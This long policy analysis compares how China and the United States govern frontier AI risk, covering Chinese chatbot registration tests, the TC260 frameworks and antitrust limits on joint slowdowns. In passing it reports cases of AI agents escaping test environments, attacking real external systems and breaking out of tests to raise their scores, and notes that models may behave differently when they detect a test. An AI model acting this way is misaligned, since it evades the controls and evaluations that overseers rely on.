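Chinese law does not fill this gap, according to Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. In an interview with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, summarised by ChinAI, Zhang said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming and relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government".

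If Zhang is right, the pledge goes further on paper than the rules do, since it promises red-teaming before every release. A company that skipped the red-teaming would then break no rule on frontier AI, and the government would probably find out only if someone at the company reported it. Researchers who find a serious danger may well report it, but a company that runs no tests has less to report, so relying on reports can give developers a reason not to test.

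### Safety statements to investors

Two signatories, Zhipu and MiniMax, have also made public statements under stricter conditions. Both had to publish a prospectus for investors as part of their public share sales in Hong Kong in January 2026. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* describes the prospectuses as informative about the companies' views on AI and internal culture as well as their finances. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* describes them as a new source of information on how large Chinese developers present AI safety.

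A false statement in a prospectus is riskier for a company than a false entry on CAICT's website. Under Hong Kong law, investors who lose money because of an untrue statement in a prospectus can seek compensation from directors, among others, and people who authorised the prospectus can face criminal charges. MiniMax and Zhipu had to take this liability into account because both offered shares in Hong Kong, although MiniMax is a Cayman Islands company and Zhipu a mainland Chinese one.

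A company that contributes to a website of good practices has reason to describe its strengths. In a prospectus it also has reason to admit weaknesses, because investors who were clearly warned will find it harder to sue later. A prospectus warning that the company's safeguards could fail might therefore be more informative than a dozen website entries about safety teams. Investors and courts can also act whether or not the Chinese government cares about frontier risk, although they need a false statement that mattered to investors and usually a financial loss.

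This liability does little to enforce the pledge. It covers what the company told investors, so a developer that never mentioned red-teaming in its prospectus could stop doing it without having misled anyone. It also protects shareholders, not the people a dangerous model might harm. Other signatories, such as Alibaba and Tencent, are listed companies, but their reporting duties do not require them to publish test results for each model.

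### Whether regulators check in private

Defenders of the Chinese system can plausibly reply that the lack of published checks proves little, because regulators may check in private. Companies already have to test models for registration with the CAC. CAICT knows which two coding models it rated high risk, and its parent ministry can ask for the names. Regulators also have good reason for secrecy, since a detailed report on how a model helped testers write malware could help attackers.

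The lack of public reports alone is weak evidence that regulators do not check frontier risks in private. For example, an observer who thinks there is a 50% chance that they do, and a 90% chance that any such checks would stay secret, should lower the first estimate only to about 47% after hearing nothing. These numbers are invented, but the drop will be similarly small whenever private checks usually stay secret.

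Evidence about the regulators' rules, skills and interests counts for more, and most of it goes against the reply. According to Zhang, no rule regularly gives regulators red-teaming results to inspect. The gap Asia Society found between authority and expertise limits private checks as much as public ones. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) adds that Chinese authorities still focus mainly on information security and politically sensitive content, and much less on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Their interests may be widening, since *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and from the use of AI in biology, but flagging these risks falls far short of testing models for them.

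The reply is therefore most convincing for cyberattacks, where CAICT has shown that it can test models and MIIT has an obvious interest in the results. It is less convincing for biological weapons, which the published CAICT results do not cover, and least convincing for loss of control, which CAICT ranks fairly low.

Rival companies and foreign governments would still need evidence that they can see, but CAICT could publish some without releasing everything. It could inspect the red-teaming records of all 22 signatories and publish only how many had tested every model before release. It would not have to name any company or reveal any weakness, and it already publishes anonymised ratings in much the same way.

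## China's content rules and the registration of AI models

No outsider has publicly checked whether Chinese developers keep their safety pledge. The CAC does, however, check a chatbot's answers for political content before its public release, and can keep the product off the market if it objects to them.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) draws its power over generative AI from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which it and six other agencies issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. The measures require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to subvert state power, endangers national security or damages the country's image. They also cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report to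 the authorities.

The measures apply only to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, so a company can train a very capable model and use it internally for months without registering it. This limit makes sense for content control, since a model without public users doesn't spread forbidden text, but less sense for frontier risk, since a model could escape its test environment or help someone on the developer's staff do harm before any launch.

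### How a company registers a chatbot

Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register, and nearly every public chatbot falls into this category. A company whose product only calls another company's registered model can usually follow a simpler procedure with the regulator's provincial office.

The company first assesses itself, checking its training data, model and filters against a list of 31 risks in GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that TC260 drafted and that took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard's main figures come from a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024. The standard is formally only recommended, but a company that wants its registration has little reason to ignore it.

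Next, the company writes banks of test questions, draws random samples from them and counts the acceptable answers. The main thresholds are as follows.

| What the company tests | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | – | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | – | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
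| Answers across all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

Because of the last row, companies cannot pass by blocking every question. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and a model that refused to discuss them would fail. Companies therefore have to train their models to give acceptable answers about politics as well as decline forbidden questions.

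The company then sends its results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its user agreement, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Officials there read the documents and ask the model questions themselves. If the model passes, they forward the application to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews it again and, if it approves, gives the service a registration number.

Registration can take a long time. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou whose model had failed at the first attempt. The officials' reasons were unclear, so the company asked its peers what to change, and the model passed the second time after months of guessing and adjusting. Vague rules make companies cautious, because a developer that cannot tell what is allowed will usually avoid anything that might be forbidden.

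### How much of the test concerns politics

The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight are violations of core socialist values, nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as disclosing trade secrets, seven are harms to other people's rights, and two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive fields. The first group includes subversion, separatism and damage to the national image, but also terrorism and obscenity, so even that group is only partly political.

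TC260's 2024 document set a minimum of 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 for each of the other 14. The eight risks in the first group, core socialist values, make up about 26% of the list but account for 400 of the 1,130 minimum questions, or about 35%. The questions that a model must refuse all come from the first two groups.

The list has no category for biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* notes that the final national standards on AI security kept the drafts' focus on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks. A company could include a question about nerve agents under terrorism, but it could also pass by filling that category with questions about extremist propaganda.

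The pass marks would also work poorly for frontier risk. If a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, which is enough to pass, someone who tries 20 differently worded requests has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. This may be tolerable for political content, since one forbidden paragraph does little damage and a censor can delete it. But one good answer on how to make a pathogen may be all an attacker needs.

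### Registrations and penalties

The CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and more than 700 by the end of 2025. Its published lists name only the services that passed, so outsiders cannot tell how many applications failed.

The Interim Measures set no fines of their own. The draft of April 2023 proposed fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but the final version refers regulators to existing laws. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can warn a provider, order it to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspend the service, which matters far more to a large company than a 100,000-yuan fine.

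Regulators have used these powers. In 2024, a district office of the CAC in Chongqing found that an AI writing website called Kaishanhou had generated prohibited information. It warned the operator and made it suspend the writing function for 15 days. In the first phase of a 2025 national campaign against AI misuse, the CAC reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, and removing over 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content. Many of these cases involved issues like face-swapping tools and unregistered products, so the totals cover more than political censorship.

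Criminal law can also apply to content violations, whereas breaking a frontier-risk pledge carries no comparable penalty. In September 2025 a Shanghai district court sentenced two developers of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, to prison for producing obscene material for profit. One received four years and the other eighteen months, and both appealed.

The best-documented penalties fell on small operators rather than leading developers. Regulators may deal with large companies in private, or the leading companies may comply before anyone has to punish them. DeepSeek's app, for example, declines to discuss the 1989 crackdown around Tiananmen Square. The low number of public penalties against famous companies is poor evidence of weak enforcement, because the CAC can get what it wants by withholding a registration number.

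### What Chinese labs make of it

After attending the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Alvin Wang Graylin wrote in a report published by Asia Society that China's frontier labs generally treated safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. They followed government rules and already found them burdensome. He also found that regulators still focused on controlling information and that loss of control over AI was largely absent from the labs' priorities, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention.

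Graylin relied on conversations at a single conference, and people who complain about regulation have an interest in how it is judged. Several of them argued that American chip restrictions make Chinese models less safe, because a lab short of computing power is more likely to cut corners on testing. That may be true, but the argument also suits companies that want more chips. The rest of Graylin's account is easier to believe, because the registration standard encourages labs to treat safety as compliance and test for what the CAC tests.

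This attitude only partly supports the critics of the Chinese pledge. Companies that do what the rules require would presumably also run frontier-risk tests if a rule required them, however little they cared about the subject. But the same attitude makes a pledge that no rule enforces look weak, because compliance is optional.

### From content to frontier risk

The content rules show that the Chinese state can make AI companies act against their commercial interests. Companies delay launches, pay people to read training data and accept a duller product because the CAC requires it. The state has chosen to use this power to control content, and the rules don't show that it could enforce promises about frontier risks equally well right away.

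Parts of the registration system would be easy to apply to other risks. The CAC already requires companies to pass a check before launch, has provincial offices that handle applications, and can refuse them. Under the deterrence test, registration makes detection much more likely because regulators question the model themselves before its public release. The same check could cover any risk that officials know how to test for.

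The testers' skills would carry over less well to safety testing. An official can judge whether an answer about Tiananmen is acceptable by reading it. Judging whether an answer about a virus would help someone build a weapon requires a biologist, and perhaps laboratory work. Loss of control is even harder to test for, because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently afterwards. Users also help police content by reporting what they see, but few would recognise a dangerous protocol.

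The Party also has obvious reasons to fear a chatbot that spreads criticism of its leaders, and it has decades of practice controlling the media. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) conclude that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with data privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. They do not expect this to change, but they see growing attention to larger risks.

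### Signs that priorities are widening

TC260 published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The Straits Times reports that the first version, published a year earlier, had already raised the possibility that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Framework 2.0 added a principle on preventing loss of control and proposed "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. It also addressed the risk of AI helping people with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed that developers leave sensitive material about them out of their training data. According to Sheehan and Singer, it was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models, although the only remedy it proposed was better assessment of how flaws spread from such models.

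Framework 2.0 is not binding. Sheehan and Singer think TC260 wrote it mainly for a Chinese audience, not to impress foreigners as its official English translation might suggest. TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations a week later, and the first version had led to work on Chinese standards within four months. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would.

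So far, state guidance has led to binding rules mainly on content. Rules and a standard on labelling AI-generated material took effect in September 2025, a year after the first framework. That framework also covered loss of control, but two years later there was still no binding test for it. The comparison is a little unfair, since a label is much easier to specify than a test for self-replication, but it suggests that guidance becomes law fastest where the CAC already wants a law.

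A standard for grading AI risks could help close the gap. TC260 invited organisations to help draft one ten days after releasing Framework 2.0. The framework grades risks by how intelligent a system is, where people use it and how widely, and SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels, from low to extremely serious. A grading standard would let regulators attach stricter duties to the top levels. Until they do, a company can release a model whose risk it rates "extremely serious" without breaking any rule.

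There is more specific guidance on AI agents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page TC260 report that lists 11 security threats from agents. Most are near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but the report's remedies also include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. The report is research and imposes no duties, while the binding regulation mentioned in the newsletter's title covers AI companions rather than agents.

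In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Developers must improve their ability to discover, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines address companies directly and name "operational loss of control" as a risk, which makes them the closest thing to a frontier-risk duty among the measures of 2025 and 2026. However, a duty to improve sets no minimum level, so it is hard to say what would count as a breach.

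### Xi's speech and the warnings of September 2026

Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the World AI Conference for the first time in July 2026 and said that AI should "always remain under human control". He told the authorities to watch for risks both in the technology itself and from its use. Paul Triolo, another Asia Society expert, heard a leading AI safety researcher joke that they could have written the safety passages themselves. Safety was one of several themes, as Xi also promoted open-source AI and announced 5,000 training places for people from developing countries.

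A speech by Xi creates no legal duty for a company, but it matters because Chinese officials look to such speeches to learn what their superiors will reward. An official who wants to spend money on testing for loss of control can now justify it by quoting the country's leader. That case was harder to make when only a technical committee had raised the subject. The wording is also general enough to let an official who prefers to do nothing carry on that way. For example, it is unclear whose control Xi means, a question SCSP raises.

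That ambiguity might even help. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the Party's. A leadership that wants to control information therefore has its own reason to fear such a system, without first adopting foreign ideas about safety. Loss of control may become a state priority more easily than its absence from the registration standard suggests.

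Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that a CAC official, Wang Lihong, named five kinds of AI risk at a press conference on 1 September 2026. The second was "extreme loss of control". Wang cited recent cases at large technology companies in which agents escaped their test environments during safety evaluations and attacked real external systems, and said that the risk called for high vigilance.

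Wang's warning about biology was milder and did not mention weapons. Wang listed it under misuse, after illegal and harmful information, and said that AI might lead to breaches of research ethics by lowering the barriers to entry in ethically sensitive fields such as biology and genetics. An ethics committee would be a natural response to the risk Wang described, but it would do little to prevent terrorism.

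The fifth risk on Wang's list was "technological hegemony" by certain countries, including the use of false test reports on AI models to smear others. A foreign laboratory that finds a Chinese model dangerous may therefore have trouble persuading the CAC to act on its results. Wang was answering a question at a press conference, so none of his remarks were binding.

Later that month, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay that put the risks in a different order. Chen named six risks, beginning with a threat to the security of China's political regime, according to Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Chen warned that hostile forces could use fake audio and video to divide society, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader might set off unrest. The essay also covered the danger that advanced American models pose to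 China's critical infrastructure, so the ministry's interest in AI has grown beyond content, though political security still comes first.

### Framework 3.0

TC260 released the third version of its framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of that year's cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) notes that one of the CAC's technical centres helped write the framework. The preface describes AI as already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and raises the question of whether it could develop faster than people can foresee or control.

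The new text is more concrete than its predecessors. TC260 cites reports of models that broke out of a test environment to raise their scores, and treats such behaviour as a challenge to testing. It calls for research into common rules for catastrophic risks and for timely measures against dangers to human survival. The principle on loss of control now ends with the demand that AI always remain under human control, in nearly the same words Xi had used two months earlier. Xi's speech evidently influenced the committee's wording, although the committee had adopted the principle before he spoke.

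Framework 3.0 does not bind companies either. In an interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it guidance rather than mandatory law. Wen added that regulators can measure companies against it when supervising them, and that companies that follow it voluntarily may win customers' trust. The registration standard shows how this can work, because it is also formally voluntary but has force through the CAC's review. The framework's passages on loss of control have no such review behind them.

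Chinese diplomats already use the framework to reassure other countries. On 15 September a journalist asked the foreign ministry how China assessed the risk of people using AI to make biological weapons. The business news outlet Yicai reported that the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, pointed to the framework released the day before and to China's efforts to improve its laws and rules. Guo did not name any rule that requires developers to test for this risk.

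### Whether an AI law would change this

China's government has been slow to pass a general AI law. After issuing its rules on generative AI, the CAC did not rush to issue further binding law and relied on TC260's yearly frameworks to keep its influence, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. That research is well short of a bill, and further from a duty that a court or regulator could enforce.

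Legal experts wrote the drafts that have attracted attention. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* covered an updated draft in 2025, and *AI Safety in China* listed further expert drafts in October 2026. These drafts are not binding, so they currently create no enforceable duties on frontier risk. Geopolitechs observed in its account of Framework 2.0 that many academic debates on AI governance seem to have little influence on policy.

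Experts have nevertheless proposed workable ways to create such a duty. The Model AI Law, which scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences first published in 2023, would have a national AI office keep a "negative list" of risky products and technologies that developers would need a licence for. The licensing system would cover frontier risk if the list included the most capable models and the office could demand test results before granting a licence. It would also need to cover models that companies use only internally, which the Interim Measures leave out. TC260 has already written that AI must be controllable, so a law that only repeated this would add little.

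The government has so far preferred to add AI provisions to existing laws. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 included a clause on AI development and safety, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that the clause created no new binding obligations for developers and worked mainly as a policy signal. The same revision strengthened content control by raising the maximum fine for network operators that fail to stop prohibited information to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the most serious cases.

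China could require developers to address frontier risks without first passing an AI law. TC260 could add help with biological weapons and cyberattacks to the 31 risks in the registration standard, with question banks to test for it and a much stricter pass mark. Some of the tests could come from CAICT's voluntary benchmark. The CAC could then refuse to register a chatbot that failed, as it can now refuse one that gives unacceptable answers about the Party.

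## Antitrust law and joint restraint by AI companies

The CAC's registration system deals with one company at a time, but slowing AI development would require rivals to hold back together. Proponents of state-guided coordination are largely right that antitrust law makes agreements to do so risky for American companies. Their case is weaker on China, where the law also forbids such agreements and companies have made little use of any advantage they have over American ones.

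### Why an agreed slowdown is risky in the United States

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing and usually agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an agreed pause could look very much like an agreement to limit output, because rivals would be promising each other not to develop or release products.

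A safety defence might fail even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An AI company that said competition was making its industry unsafe would be making a similar argument.

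The outcome is uncertain, since no court has ruled on an AI pause. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to an unfamiliar arrangement, or to an industry that can't offer its product without some cooperation, such as sports leagues, which need common rules. AI risks also fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies, which might persuade a judge to treat a pause more leniently.

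A company's lawyers have to consider the risk of being sued over a joint pause. Private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses, and state attorneys general can bring cases even if the federal government approves of the pause. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a six-month slowdown made their subscriptions 5% less valuable. The loss would be $120 million and the damages $360 million. A very large company could afford that, but it would also face years of litigation and have to hand over internal documents.

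The risk depends heavily on how companies design the pause. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers stop work on similar models when they are told, and everyone resumes once the model meets agreed safety thresholds. Felstead assessed the four versions of the scheme as follows.

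| Version | What makes companies pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the companies | High, possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells every company when to pause | Easier to defend, but it may still work like a joint limit on output |
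| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None, because the companies are obeying the law |

Felstead points out that features such as firm commitments, notices to rivals, verification and consequences for companies that defect make a pause effective, but also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. American companies can therefore lower their legal risk by keeping a joint promise vague, but that makes it less credible. This tradeoff is the strongest evidence that antitrust law puts them at a disadvantage.

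### Which cooperation is safer

Companies can cooperate on safety without limiting what they sell, for example by testing each other's models, reporting incidents and near misses, sharing evaluation methods and writing common technical standards. In a 2025 paper, Felstead considers joint red-teaming and incident reports unlikely to raise serious antitrust problems and expects courts to uphold most such work. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models in 2025.

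They tested only public models, however, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators, according to Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. A competitor with access to an unreleased model can learn what is coming and roughly when. Companies that exchange release dates or pricing plans may find it easier to stop competing, even if they never agree to do so. Warning each other that a certain attack gets past a model's safeguards carries much less of this risk, if the companies leave out their commercial plans.

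Existing law protects some joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures. Companies that notify the government can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But the protection requires a contract, which is awkward for researchers who need to warn a rival quickly. It also excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so a joint testing programme could qualify, but an agreement to delay releases probably could not.

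Fear of antitrust law can deter companies from cooperating even where the law allows it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes how this fear has affected the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All three reported this year that Chinese labs were engaged in large-scale adversarial distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify the practice, and had not discussed how to counter it because of antitrust concerns. Because these companies had a strong commercial interest in stopping the copying, their caution is better evidence of a real obstacle than a complaint that antitrust law hinders safety work, which they might not want to do anyway.

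The article is not a neutral source, since its writers helped develop a bill that would protect such cooperation. It also acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries keep the companies from cooperating. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months, and none did. Felstead attributes this to each lab's doubt that the others would follow, which would have been a problem even without antitrust law.

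### The slowdown proposals of 2026

Three years later, some companies were willing to discuss slowing down. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote in an essay that the company expected to slow or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The essay responded to the prospect of AI systems that design their own successors. It argued that a pause by one company would mostly change who was ahead.

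OpenAI's charter has long contained a different conditional promise. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Felstead notes that OpenAI could stop competing unilaterally, but would presumably need the other company's consent to assist it, which might amount to an agreement to restrict output. The charter doesn't define when the promise applies, so OpenAI may never have to test whether assisting would be such an agreement.

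In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He cited AI's growing role in building new AI, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of the company Hugging Face. He proposed three steps. First, each company would admit independent evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do alone. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek coordination with authoritarian states. Amodei wrote that some forms of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

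That support could be fairly limited. Amodei suggested that the US government mediate talks between the companies, or at least enable them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI CEO Sam Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but replied that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before beginning the work.

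The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Altman is right about anything a company can do alone, including Amodei's first step of admitting outside evaluators. Amodei needs the waiver for limits on the rate of progress, which would do little for a company unless its rivals accepted them too. Altman does not explain in his reply how companies could agree on such limits without the legal risk that Felstead describes.

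### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent other subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly on the day the essay appeared, when Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. They say slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

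*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when senior employees of several labs signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

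A plaintiff's main difficulty will probably be proving an agreement. Under the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, similar behaviour by competitors is not enough without facts that suggest they agreed on it. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed a proposal, which is less than promising to delay a particular model. But if the companies later slowed down at the same time, a court might read those statements as an offer and acceptance. Companies that want to make conditional promises credible have to come closer to making such an offer and acceptance.

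The suit also raises a fair question about who should decide how fast AI develops. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. A slowdown could protect the public or shield the leading companies from cheaper competitors, and outsiders might struggle to tell which.

The companies had not responded to requests for comment the day after the filing. The press coverage, from September 2026, reports no ruling. The suit is evidence that talk of a joint slowdown can quickly lead to litigation, but it does not yet show how a court would treat such a slowdown.

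### Guidance, exemption or a legal requirement

The United States could remove much of the antitrust obstacle itself. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them. They have since asked for public comments on new guidelines. RAND, the Mercatus Center and the Competitive Enterprise Institute were among the organisations that asked for guidance on AI security. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI labs but thinks new guidelines would help, particularly if they explained when a pause could be judged under the rule of reason.

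Guidance is quicker than a law and leaves regulators free to act against ordinary collusion. But it would not have prevented the subscribers' suit, because federal agencies cannot bind private plaintiffs. There is a precedent in cybersecurity, where the two agencies announced in April 2014 that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Enough doubt remained that Congress passed an explicit exemption in December 2015.

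A bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would create a similar exemption for AI. It would cover six kinds of risk, including AI helping people make biological weapons and humans losing much of their ability to oversee or disable an AI system. Unlike the cybersecurity law, it would also protect coordinated delays in developing or releasing models. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before such a delay, and prove that they acted in good faith and only to address one of the listed risks. The department could still ask a court to stop the delay. These conditions would make it harder to disguise a cartel as a safety measure, but companies would still have to defend themselves if someone sued.

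A law requiring developers to pause when a model crossed a dangerous threshold would solve the antitrust problem more completely, because the companies would be following a legal duty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, but he rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. President Trump had already dismissed the September calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

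The American government can nevertheless bring rival companies together. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September. A company can carry out each of these measures alone. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

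Official sponsorship would not by itself make a stricter accord legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had jointly bought up surplus gasoline to raise prices. The companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved the scheme, but the Court held that this gave them no immunity because they had not obtained it through the procedure Congress had set. Congress has created such procedures for emergencies. In 2020 the government used the Defense Production Act to give medical suppliers that coordinated during the pandemic a defence against antitrust claims.

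A waiver from Washington would also not exempt companies from European law. Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust*, which focuses on the European Union, finds potentially significant conflicts between competition law and proposals for AI companies to cooperate. EU law allows some restrictive agreements that bring wider benefits, provided consumers get a fair share of those benefits and competition remains, but the companies would have to show that their pause met these conditions.

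### What China's Anti-Monopoly Law says

China's general competition law, the Anti-Monopoly Law, took effect in 2008 and was amended in 2022. Article 17 forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices, limit output or divide markets. It also forbids them from agreeing to restrict the development of new technologies or products, which describes an AI pause more directly than anything in the Sherman Act. Regulators can fine a company 1% to 10% of its previous year's sales for carrying out such an agreement.

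Article 20 exempts several kinds of agreement, including those that improve technology, set common product standards or serve public interests such as environmental protection and disaster relief. In most of these cases, companies must prove that consumers will share the benefits and that the agreement won't seriously restrict competition. A pause among all the leading developers might fail the last condition. But the article also lets the State Council, China's cabinet, specify further exemptions, and companies don't have to meet this burden of proof for those. The Chinese government could therefore exempt a safety pause without new legislation, whereas an American exemption would normally require an act of Congress.

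Trade associations get no general exemption. Article 21 forbids them from organising agreements that the law bans, and regulators can fine them up to 3 million yuan (about $420,000). Lawyers might disagree about whether AIIA is a trade association, because its members include universities, but the ban on such agreements would apply to its member companies either way. The law also forbids government bodies from abusing their powers to force companies into monopoly agreements.

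### What official sponsorship changes in practice

Chinese technology companies cannot assume that the Anti-Monopoly Law will never apply to them, though supporters of a tough line on China often treat these rules as meaningless. *Why Is the FTC Working With Temu While China Advances in AI?*, an article from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, asserts that Beijing has a "pro-trust" policy of encouraging or even requiring mergers. It attributes the crackdown on Alibaba to its founder's defiance of the Party. That may explain why the government chose Alibaba, but regulators fined the company under the Anti-Monopoly Law for stopping merchants from selling on rival platforms.

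China's Anti-Monopoly Law can also constrain industry associations. In July 2023, the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers had 16 carmakers, including Tesla and BYD, sign a pledge not to disrupt the market with abnormal prices. Two days later, the association withdrew the clause on prices because it conflicted with the law, even though the government wanted an orderly car market.

The Chinese government has defended companies accused of illegal coordination. In 2005, American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C manufacturers for fixing export prices and limiting supply through a chamber of commerce. China's Ministry of Commerce told the court that it had required the companies to do so. After years of appeals, an American court dismissed the case in 2021 out of respect for Chinese law. The scheme began before China's Anti-Monopoly Law existed and concerned exports, so the case is an imperfect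 guide to how China would treat a domestic AI pause. Still, if the government ordered a pause, it would be unlikely to let its own regulator punish companies for obeying.

The main legal difference is therefore who can bring a case. China's competition regulator and MIIT both answer to the State Council, which can settle disagreements between them. Chinese companies can also face private antitrust suits, but Chinese law doesn't offer triple damages. In the United States, four subscribers could take the largest AI companies to court within a week, regardless of the White House's position. State backing gives Chinese companies a legal advantage, but only for restraint that senior officials want. The car pledge suggests that an association cannot count on the same protection when it acts on its own.

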